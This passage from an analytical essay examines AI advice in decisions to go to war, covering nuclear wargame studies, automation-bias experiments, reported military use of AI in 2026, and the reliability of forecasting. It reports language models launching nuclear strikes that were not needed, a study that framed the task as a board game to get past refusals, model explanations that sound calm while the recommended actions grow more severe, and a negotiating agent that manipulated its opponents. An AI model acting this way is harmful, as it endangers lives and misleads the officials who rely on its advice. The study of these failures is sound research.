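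| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

The right-hand column shows the clearest case of unnecessary force in any of these experiments, because Alpha would have won without launching. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs. The four models not in the table also launched in most runs, and they were not significantly more restrained in Japanese.

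Touchent then varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately, using Sonnet in the version where Alpha is winning. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it was prompted in English and instructed to reason in English. The rate fell to 37 per cent when the prompt stayed in English but the instruction was to reason in Japanese, and to 7 per cent when both were in Japanese.

The instruction to reason in English, a single sentence with no reference to war or morality, also more than doubled Sonnet's launch rate. Without it, Sonnet had launched in only 40 per cent of runs in the same situation.

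In the winning version in English, 13 of Sonnet's 30 answers used moral terms such as "genocide" or "ethical". Only one of those 13 ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the other 17. The moral language may have influenced the decision, or both may have had the same cause. Touchent suggests that Japanese vocabulary about the atomic bombings could explain the restraint, but this is speculative. Gemini Pro's Japanese answers mostly argued that a launch had no strategic purpose, without mentioning victims.

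Other languages did not reliably produce restraint. In the winning version, Gemini Pro launched in 53 per cent of English runs and in every French and Portuguese run. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, and its wording could have affected the results, but not the difference between English and Japanese reasoning on the same English prompt. Touchent also presented the task as a board game because several models, Sonnet in particular, refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The design therefore removed refusal, which might be the most important safeguard in practice.

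### Comparisons with people

It is hard to tell whether a model is unusually aggressive without human players to compare it with. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) make a partial comparison in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six models the same briefings and options that students at American universities had received in four exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire.

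In the first round, the models chose the same action as the student groups between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. That was little better than chance, since each decision had three to six options and picking at random would have matched the students roughly 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

Students and models both chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices fell somewhere in the middle, so these results do not mean the models were more warlike. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation throughout. An official who read only the explanations could miss that the recommended actions were becoming more severe.

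Students are a limited stand-in for a government, and another group of students might also have disagreed with the first. A fair comparison would also have to allow for time, because a model's single answer may be more like a leader's first reaction than the decision he reaches after days of argument. On the first day of the Cuban crisis, Kennedy said he was certainly going to attack the missiles, but by the fifth he had chosen the blockade.

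### Why models might escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame models' failure to de-escalate on the texts they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they voice their doubts in private. The transcripts of Kennedy's meetings are among the few records of such doubts.

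This explanation is plausible but untested. Training otherwise identical models on different collections of texts could test it. The explanation also has to account for the large differences between models that were presumably trained on many of the same books. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games to a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. He thinks this makes GPT-5.2 tend to avoid escalating until defeat looks certain, though he accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

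Panda and Reddie raise a more basic objection to these games. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models can show only how language models behave. This is a strong reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do, but a much weaker objection to using them to find out what a model would advise, since that is a question about the model's behaviour.

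This behaviour varies widely from one test to another. GPT-5.2 was tested in all four of the 2026 studies. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen's escalation scenarios. In Payne's tournament it was the most restrained model without a deadline and one of the most dangerous with one. In Touchent's prompt, the model had to win and faced no penalty for launching, whereas in Jensen's it was asked to advise a real country. Neither figure is a general measure of how aggressive GPT-5.2 is.

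Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and results for one model are a poor guide even to others from the same company. In Touchent's English runs with Alpha level, Claude Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time and Claude Opus never did. Jensen and colleagues add that the instructions, documents and tools an organisation gives a model can change its answers, and they recommend testing the complete system that officials will use. An armed force that relied on a published score for a similar model could be badly wrong about the advice it will get.

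## How AI advice changes human deliberation

Officials have to read, summarise and pass on an AI system's recommendation before a leader can act on it. They may correct a bad recommendation, or make it look more certain than it was. If the software left out a peaceful option, they may never learn of it.

### How a peaceful option can drop out

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes several levels at which AI could contribute to a decision to use force. At the lowest, it does a junior analyst's work, such as spotting enemy vehicles in a photograph. Above that, it looks for patterns in an enemy's movements or communications. At the highest, it sets out what is likely to happen and may recommend what to do. A leader may see only the final recommendation and so miss an error made much earlier.

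The wording of a question can settle the answer. An official who asks how to destroy the missiles in Cuba, rather than how to get them removed, has already excluded a deal. Even describing the same outcome as a loss rather than a gain can matter, because people tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, a pattern that psychologists explain with prospect theory. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that language models facing geopolitical choices also took more risks when the wording presented the choice as one between losses, with two exceptions, both in a scenario about trade. But the effect was weaker than in civilian scenarios, and the models chose outright escalation only once in more than 700 decisions. A staff officer who describes a settlement as giving up 20 per cent of the territory may therefore get riskier advice than one who describes it as keeping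 80 per cent, though probably not advice to attack.

Options can also disappear when software ranks them. In the earlier worked example, war was certain to succeed, sanctions had a 50 per cent chance and talks had a 30 per cent chance. Suppose a program ranks the three by their chance of success, and an official puts the top two in a one-page brief. The brief leaves out talks, although trying them first and fighting only if they failed would lead to the fewest expected deaths. The mistake was to rank each measure only on its own. If the list had included talks followed by war if they failed, that option would have tied with war for first place, because it is just as certain to succeed.

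The way a brief displays confidence can do similar damage. A screen that showed the talks' 30 per cent chance of success in red, labelled "unlikely", would be accurate, but a busy minister who saw it could easily decide to skip the talks, even though any chance above one in eleven justified trying them. A standard format can also hide uncertainty, as it probably did in the false report about the Chinese ship.

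Developers tune language models to give agreeable and convincing answers, which Müller and colleagues warn may strengthen what a user already believes. An adviser who favours a strike and asks a chatbot why talks would fail will get a list of plausible reasons. If he forwards the list without the question, it looks like an independent assessment.

Someone who notices that an option is missing may be in no position to object. Müller and colleagues focus mainly on integrators, the engineers, lawyers, project managers and others who fit an AI system into a government's existing procedures. Integrators have to understand both the software and the people using it, so they are well placed to notice when the two don't suit each other. But they may keep quiet because their users are ministers and generals, who can overrule them or end their contracts. Integrators also have few opportunities to test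 the system with its users, since only a handful of people hold such posts at any time.

If integrators add too many checks, a minister may go back to the free public version. Müller and colleagues compare this with an incident in 2025, when senior American officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a public messaging app. They accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had the wrong number saved for a contact. Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have seen the danger if the officials had involved them in choosing the app.

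During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, by contrast, Kennedy's advisers worked in two groups, and each had to criticise the other's plan. Because objecting was part of the procedure, nobody needed unusual courage to point out a weakness in the air strike plan.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. In the second case, an official might never consider talks because the software did not list them. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore good advice because it comes from a machine.

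Relying on a faulty automated system and rejecting a correct one can both be deadly. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

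Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on these tendencies in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most of the ten rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomised whether its advice was right.

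Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Respondents who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice also switched less often than those who had got them all wrong.

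The AI adviser was not always more persuasive than the human analyst. When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as extensively tested, respondents switched their answers most often when the advice came from the human. They gave the AI's advice more weight only when both advisers were described as still in training.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since people who are wrong should follow good advice. The results by background therefore show how easily AI persuaded each group, which is only indirect evidence that they trusted it too much.

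Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, respondents could check the advice against a picture guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, civilians switched to the wrong identification in an estimated 18 per cent of their answers and cadets in 8 per cent. The study's headline figures, 9.0 and 3.9 per cent, are about half as large because they also include rounds in which the advice was right.

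The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser's description stressed extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it did not, while the civilians hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. The cadets' response would be sensible if the description were accurate, but in the experiment it had no connection with whether the advice was right. Officers who respond the same way could be misled by a supplier that exaggerates how thoroughly it has tested its product.

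The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the respondent, but their count of 1,592 is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each and received advice in about 45 per cent of them, which makes about 1,580 rounds, including those in which the algorithm agreed. The reported rejection rate therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and kept an answer that the algorithm had confirmed.

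Military training may explain why the cadets did better than the civilians, though Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove it. The difference may also be due to timing, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had far more experience of AI.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a decision about war. Respondents could often use a picture guide to check whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, but no such guide can show whether a foreign government would accept a deal. On the other hand, leaders usually have more than ten seconds to decide and can ask other people. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If software had summarised hundreds of diplomatic messages correctly, leaders might therefore check its work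 less closely and not notice when it missed an offer like Khrushchev's.

### How deference could weaken restraint

Erskine argues that AI advice could make leaders less restrained even if they believe war should be a last resort. They may feel less responsible for the decision because a machine recommended it, or treat a prediction as proof that war is permissible. For example, if software puts the chance of an enemy attack at 85 per cent, a leader may conclude that war is justified as self-defence, even though the estimate doesn't show whether a warning, a concession or a mediator could prevent the attack.

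Leaders blamed their advisers and intelligence services long before AI, so the danger is partly an old one. A chatbot, like a human adviser, can answer a minister who asks what would change its assessment. But a human adviser who thinks the minister is misusing her estimate can also protest or resign, while a chatbot will not complain to another official.

Several layers of human review may catch fewer bad recommendations than governments hope, because each reviewer may relax when the software is usually right and colleagues are also checking. Suppose that three officials each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing an error, independently of one another. The error gets past all of them 12.5 per cent of the time. If each official's chance of noticing falls to 20 per cent, the error gets past the same three people 51 per cent of the time.

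Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue more broadly that reliance on AI could change a state's structures, culture and capacities. They are most concerned about the state's capacity to learn. They say a state learns when it examines its past conduct and reforms its procedures in ways that last after the people involved have left. Their example is the British inquiry into the 2003 Iraq War, chaired by Sir John Chilcot. It reported in 2016 that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options, and that military action had not been a last resort at that point. The government then reviewed how advice and information reached ministers.

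Erskine and Davis think AI could obstruct this kind of learning in four ways:

- New systems would reroute information and disrupt the chains of command and accountability that reviewers rely on.
- Investigators might be unable to work out why a system gave the advice it did.
- Officials might allow less and less time for checking automated assessments, until the checks disappeared from the procedure altogether.
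- Systems trained on past records would tend to favour what the state has done before.

A government could make AI advice easier to trace by saving every question and answer, which would give a later inquiry a better record than most officials' memories of a meeting. But Müller and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation can differ from how it reached its answer. The record would show what ministers read, but might not show why the system wrote it.

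The bias towards the past is a particular problem when judging whether war is a last resort, because governments often keep successful compromises secret. A system trained on early American accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, which left out the deal over the missiles in Turkey, would have wrongly learned that firmness had worked without a concession. The same accounts misled human readers, but an AI system could repeat the error to many officials at once.

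Erskine and Davis offer their argument as a starting point for research and do not claim to have measured any of these changes in a real government. The Iraq case also shows how much can go wrong without AI. The British government drew its lessons after the war, from an inquiry that took seven years.

### How AI could widen the debate

The case for AI advice starts from the weaknesses of human discussion. A small group of political leaders and senior commanders usually decides whether to fight. Such groups are prone to groupthink, in which members keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. Discussion may also fail to curb hawkish biases, which lead people to take excessive risks in conflicts. Simon (2022) describes research on these biases by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues. Kertzer said that group deliberation was unlikely to reduce this sort of risk-taking.

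Senior officers also rely heavily on intuition, the military scholar Søren Sjøgren concluded in 2022 from 30 interviews with current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers. Intuition can be excellent in people who have practised a task often and found out quickly whether they were right, but few leaders get that much practice at starting wars. Software could help by showing a commander evidence that does not fit his first impression or by proposing an option he has overlooked. An American intelligence research agency is developing a program of this kind, called REASON, which comments on analysts' draft reports, suggests evidence they have missed and points out weak arguments.

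Wheeler and Holmes apply a similar idea to nuclear crises. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises their view that AI could offer an unemotional perspective and help leaders disentangle an adversary's motives. In 1962, an assessment that took Soviet fears for Cuba seriously might have suggested a US no-invasion pledge before Khrushchev proposed one. Wheeler and Holmes want people to keep control, partly because AI cannot feel fear or trust.

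Others hope that AI will help governments understand escalation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) recommends that the Pentagon use language models to study how a conflict might escalate. Peters thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

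AI advice might even slow a decision down. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, considered how AI would affect speed, perception and groupthink among the president's advisers. Their institution, the Carnegie Endowment, hosted a Taiwan crisis game that year in which leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Such delays could help keep war a last resort, provided that the other side does not use them to prepare an attack.

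More argument can also strengthen the case for war. Before the invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office produced alternative intelligence about the country's links with al-Qaeda. Douglas Feith, the senior official responsible, defended this as healthy criticism of the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin said the office had manipulated intelligence to support the administration's policy. Officials could use an AI critic in the same way by telling it to attack only the assessments that weakened the case for war.

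The effect of AI advice therefore depends largely on when officials consult the system and what they ask. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, a modern AI asked to improve the air strike would probably have produced a better strike plan, while one asked how else to remove the missiles might have brought the blockade into the discussion earlier. AI is likely to widen the debate if officials use it before they have settled on a policy, require it to consider peaceful measures, and make someone senior answer its objections. It also needs information or methods that the human analysts lack, or it will mostly repeat their mistakes. It is likely to narrow the debate if officials use it to justify a choice they have already made, or if the leader sees only one recommendation and has no time to question it.

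Wheeler and Holmes's proposal also requires the software to read a foreign leader's motives at least as well as experienced diplomats do. A thought experiment about 1962 cannot test this, because historians now know things about Khrushchev's position that Kennedy did not. If the software mistook an aggressor for a frightened government, or the reverse, its unemotional tone would make the error more convincing.

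### What is known about government use in 2026

The United States and Israel began their war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. The American military has confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

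The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude, a language model, to assess intelligence and simulate battles as well as to identify targets. Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it. The military had also used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Jerusalem Post's *America's algorithmic edge in Operation Epic Fury* adds that the model ran "what-if" scenarios for commanders.

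These reports are about fighting the war, and none shows that AI influenced the decision to begin it. They do not say whether anyone asked a model if negotiations with Iran could succeed or how Iran would respond to an attack, or whether the president saw the answers. The simulated battles are the most relevant evidence, because a prediction of easy victory could make a leader less patient with diplomacy. But the reports describe simulations during the strikes and do not say whether there were any beforehand. The Business Times complained in March that nobody had disclosed, or was obliged to disclose, what "intelligence assessments" meant in practice.

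Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that the targeting systems used in the war were producing as many valuable targets as possible but did not address whether more strikes would bring victory. He thought leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Before a war, a leader could make the same mistake by treating an impressive list of targets as evidence that fighting would achieve its aim. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, to avoid harmful strategic consequences.

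AI may also have contributed to decisions without the leaders noticing. The Jerusalem Post describes GenAI.mil, a platform intended to give millions of American service members and civilian staff access to generative AI, and a Pentagon strategy to build AI into its main decision processes. An official preparing a paper on Iran's intentions could use such a tool to summarise cables or shorten a list of options. The president might read the paper without learning that AI had helped write it. To find out whether the software had removed a peaceful option, an inquiry would need the earlier drafts and the official's questions to the model, as well as the paper that reached the president.

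## Whether a forecast can replace an attempt at peace

Suppose the president receives a paper that puts the chance of successful talks at 5 per cent, and the AI system that produced the figure has a better forecasting record than any human analyst. The president has to decide whether the state may skip the talks and fight.

Under the exhaustion reading of last resort, the state must try the talks whatever the forecast. Under the reasonable-chance reading it may skip them, since hardly anyone would call a 5 per cent chance of success reasonable. Under the least-harm reading, the answer also depends on how many more people would die if the war came after failed talks. In the earlier worked example, fighting at once would kill 10,000 people and a war after failed talks would kill 11,000. Talking first would therefore lead to 0.95 × 11,000 = 10,450 expected deaths, so the state may fight at once.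 If the adversary could not use the delay, the later war would also kill 10,000, and the state would have to talk first because that would lead to only 9,500 expected deaths.

Lango's version of last resort requires those who want war to prove that talks would fail or be substantially worse than fighting. An extra 450 deaths on top of 10,000 is hardly "substantially" worse, so they would have to prove that talks would fail. A 95 per cent forecast of failure might be enough proof if the system had a good record in similar crises.

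Every reading of last resort except exhaustion therefore allows a state to skip an attempt at peace if it has a good enough forecast that the attempt would fail. The remaining disputes are whether any forecast could be that good and whether talks matter for reasons other than their chance of success.

### The case for relying on the forecast

Governments already rule out peaceful measures without trying them, as Article 42 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to do. If a minister may skip sanctions because an ambassador expects them to fail, it would be odd to forbid relying on a system that has a better record than the ambassador. Insisting on an attempt can also lead to additional deaths, an expected 450 in the example above and many more in Aloyo's Rwandan case, where the killing continued during the talks.

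AI forecasters have improved quickly. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that they would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027, and by summer 2026 they had nearly caught up. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

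On 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A forecast from the best human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. In a crisis, an AI forecast could therefore be the only one available.

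These results are evidence of relative skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasters can only be ranked against one another, since even a perfect score would be unimpressive if the questions were easy enough. The cup's questions covered topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak over four months. A system could match the best people on these questions, yet both might be poor at predicting what a hostile leader will accept in private.

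ForecastBench, another benchmark, raises a similar doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, whose predictions were last collected in 2024. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, found that none of 527 entrants had demonstrably beaten the market price they were shown. A forecaster can do well by staying close to a good price, but bettors don't know about an offer that two governments are keeping secret, so the price doesn't reflect it.

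Better software could also make it harder for a state to claim that it has no alternative to war. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reports that researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news reports of each side's position in the Ukraine war, to look for areas of agreement. The Living Library's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* describes a simulator for the same war that draws on 374 peace agreements and ceasefires and on a strategy game played by 45 experts. A user enters preferences on territory, security, justice and the economy, and the model drafts an agreement.

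If such a program found a settlement that raised the chance of successful talks from 5 to 15 per cent, the expected deaths from talking first would fall from 10,450 to 9,350, and the least-harm reading would require talking first. A government that had the program but used it only to predict failure could hardly claim to have looked for alternatives.

General-purpose chatbots still give weak advice on resolving conflicts. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on peace negotiations, tested six of them on conflicts in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. In the first round, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) found in *AI on the Frontline* that the models gave advice without the basic checks that any human mediator would consider essential. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 26.7 to 37.1 out of 100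 in a year. ChatGPT scored highest at 47.0, just short of the pass mark of 50. IFIT's own researchers scored the first round, so the marks partly reflect one organisation's view of good mediation. Even so, a model that skips basic checks is unlikely to spot a settlement that diplomats have missed.

### Reasons to talk anyway

A forecast that talks will fail can help to make them fail, because a government that expects failure may send a junior envoy with nothing to offer. The chance of success also depends on the terms offered. On the morning of 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a forecaster who knew only the two sides' public positions might reasonably have given a settlement poor odds. That evening Robert Kennedy improved the odds by privately offering to remove American missiles from Turkey. Officials should therefore ask for a separate forecast for each offer they could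 make, including those they would rather not make.

Talks can also reveal private information, which no amount of computing can extract from public sources, so a short meeting can be worthwhile even if a full round of talks is not. Suppose 10 per cent of adversaries are serious about a deal, and full talks with a serious one succeed half the time. The overall chance of success is 5 per cent, as before. A first meeting would show whether this adversary is serious, and the delay would raise the war's death toll by only 100, to 10,100.

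If the adversary is not serious, the state fights at once after the meeting, with 10,100 expected deaths. If it is serious, the state continues the talks, with 0.5 × 11,000 = 5,500 expected deaths. Holding the meeting therefore results in 0.9 × 10,100 + 0.1 × 5,500 = 9,640 expected deaths, fewer than the 10,000 from immediate war. So the forecast justifies skipping a full round of talks but not the meeting. This calculation assumes that the meeting reveals whether the adversary is serious, which a bluffer would try to hide, but the meeting would be worth holding even if it sometimes misled the state.

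A government may also owe it to the people its war would kill to attempt peace first. Even if 95 per cent of the people charged with a crime were guilty, a judge could not convict one of them on that figure without hearing the case. Civilians in the enemy's country could likewise complain that nobody had asked their government to settle before the bombing began. But the people whom a delay would kill also have a claim, and in the Rwandan case theirs is stronger. The duty to try probably matters most when the expected deaths are close, such as 10,450 against 10,000.

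An adversary that knows about the forecaster can try to manipulate it. In the worked example, the state holds its fire as long as the chance of a settlement is above one in eleven. An adversary that wanted time to prepare could keep the forecast above that level with friendly messages and hints of concessions, as Kennedy suspected the Soviets of using their proposals as a shield. A third country that wanted the war could plant hostile messages to lower the forecast. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* summarises a discussion in which Charlie Posniak listed deliberate misrepresentation among the technical challenges for AI in negotiations. Designers could make the system ignore such messages, but then it would also miss a sincere offer.

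The government's own officials can also abuse forecasts that are easy to rerun. If one run in ten gave odds below the threshold by chance, an official who ran the system 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one such result to show the president.

### Renic's objection, and his examples

In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) doubts that better predictions would make decisions about war wiser. He examines two principles that seem to suit AI because they require estimating probabilities. The first is that a war must have a reasonable prospect of success, and the second is the presumption in *jus ad vim* against limited strikes likely to escalate into war. Renic does not discuss last resort, but his argument applies to it too, because judging whether talks would work also requires estimating the chance of success.

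Renic's main objection is that success means different things in different wars. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Software trained on past wars would compare conflicts fought for different ends. It would also give too much weight to what armies can count, such as equipment and money, and too little to morale, will and luck. Renic considers what a just peace is, and what should be sacrificed for it, "moral and political questions, not technical ones". He fears that leaders who get a percentage from a machine will forget this.

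He worries that escalation could result from action bias, a tendency to act when it would be better not to, as when goalkeepers dive for penalties instead of standing still. Software that keeps proposing strikes for approval could strengthen this tendency. It would also discourage diplomacy, because another week of talks can look like doing nothing.

Renic admits that people have a dismal record of judging wars. In one of his examples, from February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. This was an ordinary prediction with a clear answer, and they got it wrong. A better forecaster would have helped Ukraine whatever its war aims were. It is less certain that an AI would have done better, since it would have read many of the same assessments of the Russian army.

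In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy body counts and underestimated how long their opponents would keep fighting. Renic is right that they were measuring the wrong thing. But a forecast could also have addressed how many more years Hanoi would fight, and a good one might have persuaded Washington to settle earlier.

Libya in 2011 supports him best. NATO's military victory was never in doubt, so a system asked about victory would have predicted it correctly, but the answer would have been useless because the country then collapsed. Somebody had to decide that a stable Libya was part of the aim before they could ask a forecaster how likely the country was to have a single working government in five years.

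The examples therefore show that software cannot choose a government's aims, but they leave open whether it can estimate the chance of achieving each one. The choice of aim can determine whether war is a last resort. Suppose talks had a 60 per cent chance of preserving Ukraine's independence and a 2 per cent chance of returning Crimea. Ukraine's leaders would have to decide what they were entitled to fight for before they could use either figure to judge whether to keep negotiating. Renic notes that General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, urged Ukraine to seek a political settlement after its successful counteroffensive in 2022. Renic thinks it is too early to say whether Ukraine has judged wisely.

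Someone also has to decide how long talks may take before they count as a failure. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* notes that peace talks tend to take longer than people first expect. A forecast of no deal within four months could be correct even if a deal came in the fifth.

### How many crises a test would need

A government that wants to skip talks because of a forecast should be able to show that such forecasts are reliable. Suppose a system gives talks a 5 per cent chance of success in each of a series of similar crises, when the true chance is 10 per cent. In the worked example, the state should talk if the chance of success is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, so this error would lead it to skip talks it should have held.

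To find the error, researchers could compare the system's figure with the share of talks that actually failed. They might choose a test that wrongly rejects an accurate system 5 per cent of the time and catches this particular error 80 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power. The number of crises needed, n, then comes from a standard formula:

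√n = (1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05 ≈ 13.6

Suppose a system forecasts that peace talks will fail in 95% of crises, when the true rate is 90%. Detecting that error would take about 185 crises in which talks were tried, if we accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real error. With only 20 crises, the forecast would imply 19 failures and the true rate 18, so one chance outcome could hide the error.

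There have been far fewer than 185 crises between nuclear powers. Cuba in 1962, the border clashes between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 are among the best known, and they had little in common. Researchers could get a larger sample by including civil wars and border disputes, but the results might not apply to a nuclear standoff. A collection of 374 peace agreements and ceasefires includes only talks that produced a deal, so it cannot show how often talks fail.

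Relying on the forecasts would also make it harder to test them. If a state fights whenever the system predicts that talks will fail, nobody finds out whether they would have failed. The only results would come from crises in which the system gave talks a better chance. A good record on thousands of other political questions would be some evidence that the system was reliable. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, warns that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, and an overconfident prediction of failure could lead a state to give up on talks that might have worked.

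If the true chance of success in the worked example is 10 per cent, talking first leads to 9,900 expected deaths, so a state that wrongly skips the talks adds only 100. In a nuclear crisis the error could be far more serious. Suppose a war would kill 50 million people and a week of failed talks would add 100,000 deaths. Talks would then be worth trying if their chance of success was above about 0.2 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance was lower than that, researchers would need a record of about 1,500 failed talks in a row. No forecaster could have such a record, so the least-harm reading would almost always require the talks.

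### Could AI negotiators bargain faster?

If talks take too long, a government might let AI systems do the bargaining instead of predicting the outcome. In WBHM's *Is AI the future of America’s foreign policy?*, Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security suggests that AIs might eventually open a negotiation and leave people to settle the final details. He also expects bots that simulate leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, so that diplomats can test how they might respond. For the purposes of last resort, bargaining with a simulated Putin is only another forecast, whereas bargaining with a system that the Russian government has authorised could count as an attempt at peace if both governments would honour the deal.

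In the largest experiment so far, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people to write instructions for AI agents and then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. The agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job offer. Those with friendlier instructions reached agreement more often but got less for themselves when they did. The best agent overall prepared at length before bargaining, kept its plans from its opponents and reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations. All the agents ran on the same small model, which is much weaker than today's best.

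The agent that won the most for itself did so by manipulating its opponents into revealing their bargaining positions. This would be very damaging in a territorial dispute like the earlier example, where State A would accept as little as 45 per cent of the land and State B would let it have up to 80 per cent. If B's agent learned A's minimum, it could offer 46 per cent and refuse to move. A would still do better than by fighting, but it would miss out on up to 34 per cent of the land because of a security flaw in its agent.

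A neutral AI mediator might avoid this by collecting each side's limits in confidence. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that can talk privately to all the parties at once to prepare them for negotiations. Its developers tested it on a dispute between roommates. But governments would still have a reason to exaggerate. If A claimed to need 70 per cent and B claimed it could give up no more than 50, the mediator would find no overlap, even though both would accept any share for A between 45 and 80 per cent.

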